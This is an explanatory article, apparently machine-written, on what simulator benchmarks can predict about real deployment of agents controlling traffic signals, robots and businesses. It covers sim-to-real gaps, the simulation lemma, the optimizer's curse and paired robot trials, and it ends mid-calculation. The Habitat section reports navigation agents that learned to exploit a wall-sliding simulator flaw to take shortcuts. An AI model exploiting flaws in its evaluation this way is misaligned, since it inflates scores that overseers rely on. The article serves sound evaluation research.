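# How much simulator-based agent benchmarks can reveal about real-world behavior

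## What a simulator benchmark measures and what it could predict

An AI agent pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting. Developers usually test a new agent first in a simulator, a program that computes what happens after each action, and score its performance there. A benchmark fixes the tasks, the starting situation, the information the agent receives and the scoring rule, so that different agents take the same test. Researchers use such benchmarks to test agents that control robots and traffic lights, manage shops and handle customer service. Many readers take the scores as forecasts of what the agents will do once deployed, but whether they should trust a score depends on what it is meant to forecast.

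### A traffic light as an agent

For example, *LightSim* (Su and Deng, 2026) describes a simulator in which an agent controls one traffic signal at a crossroads. Every five simulated seconds, the agent receives the current phase (the set of movements that have a green light together), the density of vehicles on each approach road, and an indication of whether a queue has formed there. It then picks the next phase, and the simulator moves the traffic forward by five seconds. A run, called an episode, ends after 720 decisions, or one simulated hour.

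An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A policy can be very simple. For example, a fixed-time controller gives each direction 30 seconds of green regardless of traffic. MaxPressure, a rule from traffic engineering, gives green to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. Reinforcement learning can also produce a policy. In this method, a program adjusts its choices over many episodes to increase a numerical reward. In LightSim, the usual reward is the negative of the total queue.

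The score is typically the vehicles' average travel time, which *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) uses as the established measure. If vehicles take 95 seconds on average under a policy, the score is 95. This score measures how that policy performs in that simulator with that simulated traffic. Any statement about a real street is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

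### The families of simulator and the reasons for using them

Robot physics simulators compute how a robot's body and the objects around it move in response to motor commands. They also need to model the sensors, because a robot can't observe the physical state directly and relies on camera images and joint readings (*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2025).

Traffic simulators model traffic at two levels of detail. Microsimulators such as SUMO and CityFlow move individual vehicles in time steps of a second or less. Macroscopic simulators such as LightSim treat traffic as a fluid. They divide each road into cells and compute the flow from one cell to the next as the smaller of what the upstream cell can send and what the downstream cell can receive.

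City simulators cover a whole region. The conventional travel model calculates how many trips people make, where they go, how they travel and which routes they take, while newer models generate a synthetic population and simulate each person's activities. Economic simulators model interactions among households, firms and sometimes a government. Business simulators place the agent inside a firm. In TheAgentCompany, it works for an invented software company and has to message its colleagues, and in Vending-Bench, it runs a vending-machine business. The simulated task in *Memphis* (2026) is closer to real events because its developers built it from the messages and receipts of an actual deployment.

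The last family is simulated users, language models that play the customer in a conversation with the agent. Alcobaça and colleagues, whose work *Memphis* cites, use simulated customers to screen the digital bank Nubank's support agents before deployment.

People use these programs for practical reasons. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that each real robot trial needs hardware, a scene reset and a way to score the outcome, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that human participants are expensive and slow. LightSim, by contrast, simulates an hour of traffic at one junction in about 0.17 seconds. Safety matters as much, because learning by trial and error requires errors. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) says that reinforcement learning mostly stays in simulators because harmful actions have consequences in the real world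 and real data is scarce. A simulator can also send the same vehicles to every controller at the same moments, whereas real traffic never repeats exactly. It can also produce rare events on demand, such as a snowstorm in which half of a city's traffic detectors fail, which the city might otherwise wait years to see.

### Four kinds of prediction

A simulated score can support four separate claims about the world. Level prediction is about how well an agent will do, for example that vehicles will take 95 seconds on average. Ranking prediction is about which of several agents will do better. Response prediction is about what a change, such as more traffic or a longer minimum green, will cause. Failure prediction is about which kinds of failure will occur, such as a side street never getting a green light because the street's detector has died.

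One of these claims can be true while another is false. The table gives invented average travel times in seconds (lower is better) for three controllers on a street and in two simulators of that street.

| | Real street | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time controller | 140 | 100 | 138 |
| Queue-based rule | 124 | 84 | 121 |
| Learned controller | 120 | 78 | 124 |
| Learned controller, 20% more traffic | 150 | 109 | 130 |

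Simulator A's times are off by about 40 seconds, but it ranks the controllers correctly and closely predicts the effect of extra traffic (an increase of 31 seconds, compared with 30 on the street). Simulator B's times are within four seconds of the real ones for every controller in normal traffic, but a city that relied on it would buy the wrong controller and expect extra traffic to add 6 seconds instead of 30. The averages in the table don't show whether the learned controller sometimes keeps drivers on a side street waiting too long.

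Simple arithmetic explains the pattern. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = sim(π) − real(π),

where sim(π) and real(π) are the same score computed in the simulator and in the real setting. For two policies, then,

sim(π₁) − sim(π₂) = [real(π₁) − real(π₂)] + [G(π₁) − G(π₂)].

An error that both policies share cancels out when they are compared, however large it is. In Simulator B, the gap is −3 seconds for the queue-based rule and +4 seconds for the learned controller. The seven-second difference between these gaps is larger than the learned controller's real lead of four seconds, so the simulator ranks the queue-based rule first.

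Real cases look much like the invented ones. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports that three robot policies put away a marker in 48, 60 and 32 per cent of real attempts, and in 4, 20 and 0 per cent of simulated ones. The simulated success rates were far too low, but they ranked the policies correctly. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports a close match for one policy on a task with a cup, with success in 40 per cent of real attempts and 37.5 per cent of simulated ones. But a second policy, which succeeded in only 35 per cent of real attempts, reached 73.75 per cent in simulation, so the simulator ranked the two in the wrong order. Robotics researchers summarise the agreement between simulated and real results with a correlation, or with the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how badly a simulator misorders policies.

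Su and Deng compared two traffic simulators, LightSim and SUMO, in a sim-to-sim test, with SUMO standing in for the real world. On a road with five signals, MaxPressure ranked first in both simulators among the three controllers they shared, although about 6,300 vehicles got through in LightSim and about 4,450 in SUMO. On a grid of sixteen junctions, the two simulators' rankings of these controllers by number of vehicles served were exact opposites, which contradicts Su and Deng's conclusion that LightSim preserves controller rankings. Two learning methods also swapped ranks on the grid, which Su and Deng attribute to differences in how they set up observations and rewards in the two simulators.

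A simulator can predict the overall success rate correctly and still miss failures. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated simulated smart-home tasks on real lights and recorded them with a camera. The simulator passed all 240 light trials, but the camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. Typically, the agent had sent the command to switch off a lamp and checked the result while the lamp was still lit. A check made after the lights had settled would have missed all 42. Such a brief failure hardly matters for a lamp, but Zhan and colleagues chose lamps because they could not safely rehearse the same mistake on a real burner.

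In *Verification and validation of simulation models*, Sargent (2012) holds that a model used to answer several questions must be validated for each one. Simulation specialists recognized this long before anyone benchmarked language models.

### Where a simulator and the world can differ

Reinforcement learning researchers describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the actions the agent can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next. At the crossroads, the state includes every vehicle's position and speed and the colour of the lights. In practice, an agent usually receives only part of the state, called its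 observation.

A benchmark and the world are then two such processes, and Da and colleagues sorted the causes of the sim-to-real gap by which part differs: observation, action, transition or reward. Liu and colleagues applied the same division to language-model agents that act by calling software tools. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced each kind of difference separately for traffic signals, again with a second simulator in place of the street.

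An observation gap means that the agent receives different information in the simulator than in the real world. A traffic simulator can supply an exact count of the vehicles in every queue, but real roadside detectors fail, and some register only vehicles close to the stop line. A software agent faces a similar gap when requests contain typing errors or are in a language other than English. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which the error rate of GPT-5, a 2025 model, rose from 13.5 per cent with English instructions to 28.5 per cent with Chinese ones, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool accepted only English.

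An action gap exists when an agent's actions take effect differently in the real world than in the simulator. Most traffic simulators change the lights at once and allow any phase to follow any other. Real signal controllers often run a countdown first, and they block many phase changes. Some of the American signal rules that Al Rafi and colleagues imposed made about 43 per cent of phase changes unavailable. A software agent faces an action gap when it moves from a benchmark's tidy set of tools to a larger set that includes near-duplicates and tools with the same name.

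A transition gap means that the same action in the same state has a different result in the real world than in the simulator. For example, drivers keep different distances in rain or snow, so a queue clears more slowly than the simulator computes. For a software agent, a tool that always responded in the benchmark times out in real use or returns half of the data.

A reward gap exists when the score leaves out something that matters in use. A controller trained to cut queues may do badly once the city also counts emissions, collisions or fairness between streets. A software agent scored only on correct answers may choose slow tools or run up hidden fees.

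Al Rafi and colleagues found that performance fell under all four gaps, and that delayed light changes increased travel times the most. The gaps overlap, however. A late light change is a fault in the action, but it also alters the next state and the reward, and Da and colleagues count such knock-on effects among the causes of the reward gap.

The part of a simulator that differs from reality also doesn't determine which prediction the difference spoils. In its basic form, LightSim lets vehicles move off at full rate as soon as the light turns green. Su and Deng added a two-second start-up delay and random arrivals. The average delay under MaxPressure with a minimum green of five seconds, a policy that switches often, rose from 1.1 seconds to 40.7. A cautious variant, which switches only when the gain exceeds the loss from switching, stayed at about 1.5 seconds, so it went from slightly worse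 than the first policy to far better. A small omission in the transition rule had favoured frequent switching, which changed the ranking of the policies as well as the level of delay.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Developers check and improve a simulator in three ways. Verification checks whether the program correctly carries out its own equations or rules. Validation compares the program's output with the real system to find out whether the simulator is accurate enough for its intended use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sums up verification as solving the equations right, and validation as solving the right equations. Calibration adjusts the simulator's parameters until its output matches observed data.

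Verification is easily mislabeled as validation. In LightSim, Su and Deng simulated one road at 120 levels of demand and found that the flows matched the theoretical curve exactly. They call this fidelity validation, but it is verification by the definitions above, because the curve comes from the same theory as the program and the comparison includes no data from real vehicles.

Calibration of a traffic simulator means changing such things as the gap drivers leave to the car in front, their reaction time and the point at which they start to change lanes. TxDOT's *13.5 Calibration*, part of the Texas transport department's guidance, recommends a numerical target for the result, the GEH statistic:

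GEH = √(2(m − c)² / (m + c)),

where m is the simulated hourly flow and c the counted one. A value below 3 is an acceptable fit. A simulated flow of 1,100 vehicles against a count of 1,000 gives 3.09 and just misses.

A good fit of this sort is weak evidence, because the analyst adjusted the model's parameters to produce it. Improving the fit can even make the model worse. The Federal Highway Administration's *Travel Model Validation and Reasonableness Checking Manual* (2010) describes an analyst who lowers the number of trips in a model to match traffic counts that are too low because of a collection error. Validation therefore requires data that were not used in calibration, although the manual notes that planners do not always have any. One remedy is a backcast, in which planners fit a model to, say, a 2007 survey, run it for the year 2000, and compare the output with that year's counts.

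The right test also depends on what the model is meant to predict. The manual says that when a model is used to compare public policies, responding correctly to change may matter more than closely matching observed data. It gives the example of a model fitted to a bus system whose passengers mostly have no car and walk to the stop. Such a model may reproduce current ridership very well but poorly predict who would use a new park-and-ride service.

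This difficulty is greater with a new agent. The data used to calibrate a simulated street come from the real street under its old signal plan. A learned controller may produce queue patterns that the old plan never did, and Sargent warns that a model that is valid under one set of conditions can be invalid under another. A paired trial, in which the same agent does the same task in the simulator and in reality, would check this directly. Until someone runs one, confidence in the score has to depend on reasoning about how much errors in the simulator's parts can affect the result.

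## What theory says about errors in a simulator

In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the simulation lemma, which bounds how far a policy's simulated score can be from its real one when the simulator is slightly wrong at each step. The lemma applies to level prediction. Ranking and response prediction need separate arguments because they depend on how the errors differ between policies and on which parts of the simulator are wrong.

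### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares one fixed policy in two Markov decision processes, the simulator and the world, which share the same states, actions and discount factor γ. The policy's score is its value V, the expected sum of its rewards when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the reward one step earlier. Then

|V_sim − V_real| ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γ e_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)²).

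Rewards lie between 0 and R_max at each step, so a value lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). The reward error e_R is the largest difference between the simulated and the real reward for any state and action. The transition error e_P is the largest L1 distance between the simulated and the real next-state probabilities for any state and action, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If a queue really clears in the next five seconds with probability 0.800 and the simulator uses 0.805, the probabilities of clearing and of not clearing are each off by 0.005, so the L1 distance is 0.01.

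Lobel and Parr (2024) state the bound for R_max = 1 in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the same constant for any R_max. Kearns and Singh had limited the error in each probability separately, but later researchers limited the sum of these errors.

The proof bounds the error from one step and then sums over all steps. In one step, the simulator's reward can be off by at most e_R. The simulator can also shift at most e_P/2 of the probability from some next states to others. The values of two states differ by at most R_max/(1 − γ), so this shift changes the discounted expected value of the next state by at most γ e_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)). Both errors can recur at every later step, and summing them with the discount multiplies the one-step bound by 1/(1 − γ).

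With γ = 0.99, e_P = 0.01, e_R = 0 and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, on a scale from 0 to 100. The lemma therefore does not rule out a shift of almost half the scale from an error of half a percentage point in the probability of a queue clearing.

The bound is this large mostly because of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the score. Here it is 100 steps, or a little over eight minutes for a traffic signal that acts every five seconds. With γ = 0.9, the same transition error allows a difference of only 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the transition term grows with the square of the horizon, while the reward term grows only in proportion to it. In the worked case, a reward error of 0.01 would add one point to the bound.

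### Why the worst case is rarely the typical one

The lemma overstates even the worst-case error. Lobel and Parr observe that its proof adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. If e_P were 0.03 in the worked case, the bound would be 148.5 on a scale that ends at 100. Lobel and Parr derive a smaller bound by tracking how much probability the two processes still have in common. In the original case, this bound is 33.1 instead of 49.5.

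No one can lower that limit without further assumptions, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a real machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks down, but in the simulator it breaks down for good with probability 0.005 at each step. Its real value is 100 and its simulated value is 66.9.

The example is extreme because the effect of the simulator's mistake is permanent. Suppose instead that mechanics repair a broken machine with probability 0.1 at each step, both in the simulator and in reality. The transition error is still 0.01, but the simulated value is now 95.7, so the gap shrinks from 33.1 to 4.3. Many real systems recover like this. If a simulated driver starts a second too late, the queue gets a little longer and then clears.

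An exact formula in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) explains the difference. With the sim-to-real gap G(π) written as simulated minus real value, it becomes

G(π) = (average one-step error) / (1 − γ).

The one-step error is the error in the reward plus γ times the error in the expected value of the next state, as the simulator values it. The average covers the states and actions that the policy meets in the real world, with later steps weighted less. A large error in a state that the policy never reaches therefore doesn't affect the average, although it raises e_P. Errors in opposite directions offset each other. An error that sends the agent to the wrong state matters little if that state has about the same value as the right one, as it does for the machine because of the repairs.

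A developer can't use the formula to calculate the gap in advance, because the average depends on what the policy encounters in reality. The lemma is similarly hard to apply, since nobody can measure the largest error over every state and action of a city's traffic. The survey also gives a second version of the lemma that is closer to what developers know. It combines the simulator's average error on the data used to build it with a term for how far the new policy departs from the policy that produced those data. That term is small for a slightly retimed signal plan, but it may be large for a learned controller that behaves unlike any previously used on that street.

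### When the ranking survives

In the worked case, applying Lobel and Parr's limit to each policy separately guarantees the ranking only if one policy leads the other by more than 66.2 points in the simulator. The exact formula shows that a much smaller lead can be enough. Only the difference between the two policies' gaps distorts the comparison, and it equals the difference between their average one-step errors, divided by 1 − γ. When those averages are equal, the distortion is zero and any lead in the simulator carries over to the real world.

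A simulator error affects policies equally when they encounter it equally often. For example, LightSim in its basic form leaves out the two-second start-up delay. Two controllers that each switch 60 times an hour both gain 120 seconds of green time that they would lose in reality, so the comparison between them is sound. A controller that switches 120 times an hour gains 240 seconds, so the omission favours it over the other two.

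If the errors follow a normal distribution, it is easy to calculate how much sharing them helps the simulator rank two policies. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the difference between the scores has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If σ is 5 points and one policy is actually 4 points better, the simulator ranks the pair correctly 71 per cent of the time when the errors are uncorrelated and 96 per cent of the time when their correlation is 0.9, even though the individual scores are equally inaccurate in both cases.

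The robot trials in *YUBI-Real2Sim* fit this account. The simulated success rates were wrong by 31 percentage points on average, yet the simulator ranked the two policies correctly in eight of nine comparisons. Because all nine comparisons involved the same two policies, they are weaker evidence than nine independent tests. *CausalSim* (2022) reports the opposite case, in a simulator of rules that choose the picture quality of streamed video. It predicted how often the video would stall with errors of 2 to 28 per cent, compared with 29 to 187 per cent for one rival simulator. It still ranked two of the rules, BOLA1 and BOLA2, in the wrong order, because their real performance was almost the same.

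Sometimes a simulator's error multiplies the score instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. *Model Accuracy*, a section of a textbook on urban operations research, argues that a model could be wrong by a factor of two and still be fine for ranking alternatives, provided that the factor stays constant. The textbook also says that such a model can assess the alternatives' relative merits, which is true of percentage differences but not of absolute ones. If a simulator doubles every delay, it also doubles the seconds that a new controller appears to save, so a city that weighs those seconds against the controller's price may buy one that isn't worth the money.

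### Why optimising makes errors matter more

Developers usually compare many policies in a simulator and keep the best. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option's score is then too high on average, even if every score is unbiased. Suppose that ten policies all have a real value of 50 and that the simulator adds to each an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winning score averages about 57.7, although the winner's real value is 50. With a thousand such policies, the winning score averages about 66.2.

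The exaggeration is smaller when some policies really are better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. If their real values are equal, the winner's estimated value exceeds its real value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If neighbouring real values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54, and the best option wins 73 per cent of the time. If they are two apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. The original article gave only 0.22 and 0.05 for the excess in these last two cases, because of an error in its simulation model.

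Shared errors don't produce this effect, because only the unshared part of an error can raise one policy's score above the others'. If the errors of the ten policies had a correlation of 0.9, the winning score would average about 52.4.

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score does more damage when the simulator is less reliable for some policies than for others. Suppose policy A has a true value of 50 and its simulated score has an error with a standard deviation of 1, while policy B has a true value of 45 and an error with a standard deviation of 10. B then scores higher in the simulator 31 per cent of the time. If B's error were as small as A's, it would almost never do so. A policy that does unusual things is likely to have a large error, as B does, because developers calibrated the simulator on ordinary behaviour. A search for the highest score therefore tends to find policies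 for which the simulator is least reliable.

Training searches over many candidate policies for one that scores well in the simulator. Robotics researchers often vary the simulator's physics between episodes so that the policy doesn't rely on a single value of, say, friction. But training can use only a finite sample of these variants, and the policy that scores highest on the sample owes part of its score to the sample's peculiarities. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this "simulation optimization bias" leads to systematic overestimates of performance in the target setting. The bias occurs even when the simulator has no bugs, though a learning agent can also find and exploit bugs.

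Lobel and Parr's analysis implies that the policy that scores best in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in reality by at most twice the error limit for a single policy. In the worked case, that maximum is 66.2 points. The shortfall is that large only if the simulator undervalues the best real-world policy and overvalues the policy it ranks first, each by the full single-policy limit.

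Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull the winning score back towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If real values vary around 50 with standard deviation τ, the adjusted estimate is

50 + (score − 50) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = σ = 5, a score of 57.7 becomes 53.85. If the policies are all equally good, τ is 0 and the adjustment removes the whole apparent advantage. The formula requires σ, the size of the simulator's error. Simulated runs cannot provide it, however many there are, because they measure only how much a score varies by chance inside the simulator.

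### Which causes must be the same

Response prediction requires the simulator to have the right causes as well as plausible totals. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when an effect measured in one population carries over to another in which nobody can repeat the experiment. They call this property transportability. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the answer is

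P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over the age groups z.

P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York, y is the outcome, and do(x) means that the researchers assign treatment x instead of observing who takes it. They take the effect for each age group from the trial and weight it by that group's share of New York's population.

The same calculation can be wrong for another variable. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and that skill has no effect on the outcome but varies with age. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result carries over without adjustment. If skill differs because the ages differ, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so researchers can't tell from statistics alone which formula to use.

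Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. To leave a variable unmarked is to assume that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, no finding carries over from one population to the other. They concede that this method requires more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population.

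For a traffic simulator, the two populations are the simulated street and the real one. Suppose a new signal plan saves 10 seconds per vehicle in hours with few lorries and 2 seconds in hours with many. A simulator with equal numbers of both predicts an average saving of 6 seconds. If four-fifths of the hours on the real street have many lorries, reweighting the simulated results to match gives 3.6 seconds. This correction works only if the plan also saves 10 and 2 seconds on the real street, which requires vehicles to start, follow and queue there as they do in the program. It fails if drivers change their routes in response to the new plan and the simulator keeps the routes fixed. The Lucas critique in economics is the same objection applied to models in which people don't adapt to a new policy.

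Real data often can't reveal such a difference in advance. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, treat a simulator as the population where the experiment took place and the working system as the one where the result must apply. In their example, a shop keeps placing its usual order and sells out. Its records show that customers bought everything on the shelves, but not whether they would have bought more. If demand has risen since the developers calibrated the simulator, updating it with these records doesn't change its prediction for a larger order. Parikh and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can grow with the square of how long the system runs. The shop could find the error only by trying the larger order, which costs money if demand hasn't changed.

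### Whether anyone can validate a simulator

A more general objection comes from the earth sciences. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, where "verify" means showing that the model is true, not just that a program solves its equations correctly. This is possible only in a closed system, where every component has been established independently. Models of groundwater or climate are open because scientists know their inputs incompletely, average away fine detail, and need further assumptions even to turn an instrument's reading into data.

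A simulator can match observations and still be wrong. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate this with a person who promises to stay at home and work if it rains. Finding the person at home doesn't prove that it is raining, since there may be another reason to stay in. Similarly, different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel each other out. A traffic simulator with too few cars and drivers who are too slow to start may reproduce today's queues, but mispredict them when a new controller changes how often the cars have to start. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared hydrological models' forecasts with later events, in which no model had predicted them accurately. They say that a match can at most partly confirm a model, and they expect the same to hold for economic and artificial intelligence models.

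Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, accepts that no test can prove a model true, but argues that validation doesn't require such proof. Like Sargent, he defines validity for a particular use under particular conditions, and he adds that modellers must state the performance requirements before the test. A model with the wrong mechanisms can still predict well enough to pass.

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a version of this answer because it leaves open who decides what counts as adequate, so modellers could relax the requirement until the model passed. The objection doesn't show that the test is uninformative, but it is a good reason to fix the requirement beforehand, as Rykiel recommends, and to let the people who would be harmed by a wrong prediction help set it.

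Under both positions, past agreement does not guarantee success under new conditions. Rykiel's approach, however, gives benchmark users a test they can run. A city could require, for example, that a simulator pick the better of two signal controllers at nine or more of ten junctions where engineers try both on the street. The simulator could pass even if every travel time it predicted were wrong. Passing would support using it to choose between those two controllers at similar junctions, but a third controller that produced different queues would need a separate test.

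## Robots tested in simulation and in reality

The best evidence from paired trials comes from robotics, where one laboratory can run the same agent on a robot in a real room and in a digital copy of that room.

### The robot that slid along walls

The 2019 Habitat Challenge was a navigation contest held entirely inside a simulator called Habitat. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether such results would hold on a real robot. They trained nine agents in Habitat, with different sensors and training settings. Each agent had to drive to a point, knowing only the point's distance and direction, and stop within 20 centimetres of it.

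For the real trials, the researchers put tall cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and let the agents control a small wheeled robot. They scanned the room with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat, so the simulated runs had the same obstacles, starting points and goals. Each of the nine agents attempted five routes three times in each of three obstacle arrangements, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

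Under the contest's settings, all but one of the agents succeeded in almost every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, on a scale where 1 means the two rise together in a straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. Kadian and colleagues also scored path efficiency, which gives a successful run full credit only if the robot took the shortest route. The correlation for that score was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order in simulation and in reality.

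One cause was that when a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat moved it along the wall instead of stopping it, a convenience borrowed from video games. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. The agents had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact, so these shortcuts failed.

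Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The version with no sliding and no movement error agreed best with reality. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path efficiency, and the number of misordered pairs fell from nine to five. The average error in the simulated path-efficiency scores also fell, from 0.14 to 0.05.

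These final figures are probably somewhat flattering, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 versions using the same nine agents and did not test it on new ones. Switching off sliding has a separate justification, since the real robot does stop at walls, but removing movement error has none, because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect their model of these errors was wrong. The room was also easy, with large boxes for obstacles, an even floor and no doors (*Autonomous Embodied Agents*, 2025).

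### Three measures of agreement

Many later paired trials involve manipulation, in which a robot arm handles objects. For *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes, to test policies trained on real robot data. They also proposed a new measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), because they found flaws in the two usual ones.

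The first of these is the Pearson correlation, which Kadian and colleagues used. If policy i has real success rate Rᵢ and simulated success rate Sᵢ, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, it is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²).

The Spearman correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. For MMRV, each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order counts as a violation, whose size is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV is the average over all policies of the largest violation involving each policy, or zero if there is none.

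The following table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for four policies. Each simulator misorders one pair.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Pearson r | | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Spearman ρ | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In Simulator 1, the real scores differ from their average by 30, 10, 0 and −40 points, and the simulated scores differ from theirs by 25, −5, 5 and −25. The products of the paired differences add up to 1,700. The squared differences add up to 2,600 for the real scores and 1,300 for the simulated ones, so r = 1,700 / √(2,600 × 1,300) = 0.92. Policies B and C swap ranks in the simulator. With four policies and no ties, the Spearman correlation is therefore 1 − 6 × (1 + 1) / (4 × 15) = 0.80. The real scores of B and C differ by 10 points,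 so MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.05.

Simulator 2's error is much worse, because it ranks a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time above one that succeeds half the time. The Spearman correlation is the same for both simulators because it ignores the size of the real difference, but MMRV is four times as large for Simulator 2. Li and colleagues object to the Pearson correlation for two reasons. It is lower when the relationship is curved, even if every policy is in the right order, and it can vary widely with small differences when the policies are about equally good.

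MMRV also has a limitation: it cannot exceed 0.05 when all the real success rates lie within five percentage points of each other, even if the simulator reverses their entire order. None of the three measures shows whether simulated success rates are too high or too low overall, since adding 20 percentage points to every simulated rate would leave all three unchanged.

### Results for robot arms

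Li and colleagues aimed for a simulator just realistic enough to rank policies correctly, without copying real scenes exactly. They tested several openly available policies on two types of robot in about 1,500 episodes and found a strong correlation between simulated and real success. The simulator also reproduced some of the policies' sensitivity to changed conditions.

Several groups reported even closer agreement in 2026. Most of them tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) compared simulated success at picking up objects with results from 752 real picking episodes, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. There were fewer real episodes of opening and closing things such as drawers, and the correlations for those tasks were positive but had wider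 error bars. The simulated and real trials were not strictly paired, because the real episodes came from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced ranking of robot policies, and took place in different scenes. RoboArena's scores also gave credit for partial success, whereas the simulated task required the arm to lift the object by at least a centimetre.

Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, came closer to a truly matched pair of simulated and real tests. They reconstructed a real workspace from a short video and ran three policies on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and putting two pieces of fruit on a plate. Both settings used the same object arrangements and success criteria. Simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, and MMRV was zero on both tasks. The simulated rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low, except for one weak policy on the fruit task, whose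 two rates were the same. Each rate came from 15 trials, so each error amounts to only one or two trials. But all five errors were in the same direction, which suggests that the simulated tasks were a little too hard.

The agreement was slightly lower with more tasks. *SimFoundry*, the source of the earlier marker example, reported an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks and five types of policy, with an MMRV of 0.018.

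All of these simulators compute physics from explicit rules, but others learn from video. Given an image and the robot's next movement, a neural network generates the frames that should follow. The policy sees these frames, chooses its next movement, and the cycle repeats. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained such networks on about 600 recorded episodes per task, which one person could collect in about six hours. The tasks included threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces, which are hard to model with explicit physics. They compared four types of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks with 20 starting arrangements each. Simulated and real scores rose together on every task, but on three of the four the simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones. A developer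 can sometimes use a few real trials to correct a consistent bias like this, or the opposite bias in DREAM.

Another learned simulator matched DREAM's correlations in a test with more policies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used the opening images of real RoboArena episodes to generate 4,186 videos, each up to 30 seconds long, of eight policies attempting the same tasks. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, scored each video from 0 to 5. These scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real scores in the RoboArena ranking.

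### How much a correlation of 0.99 proves

The correlation of r = 0.989 is an estimate from eight policies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.94 to 0.998. The interval is calculated with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which turns r into a quantity whose error is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. Here z is 2.599 and the standard deviation is 0.447, so the interval runs from 1.722 to 3.475 before it is converted back to r.

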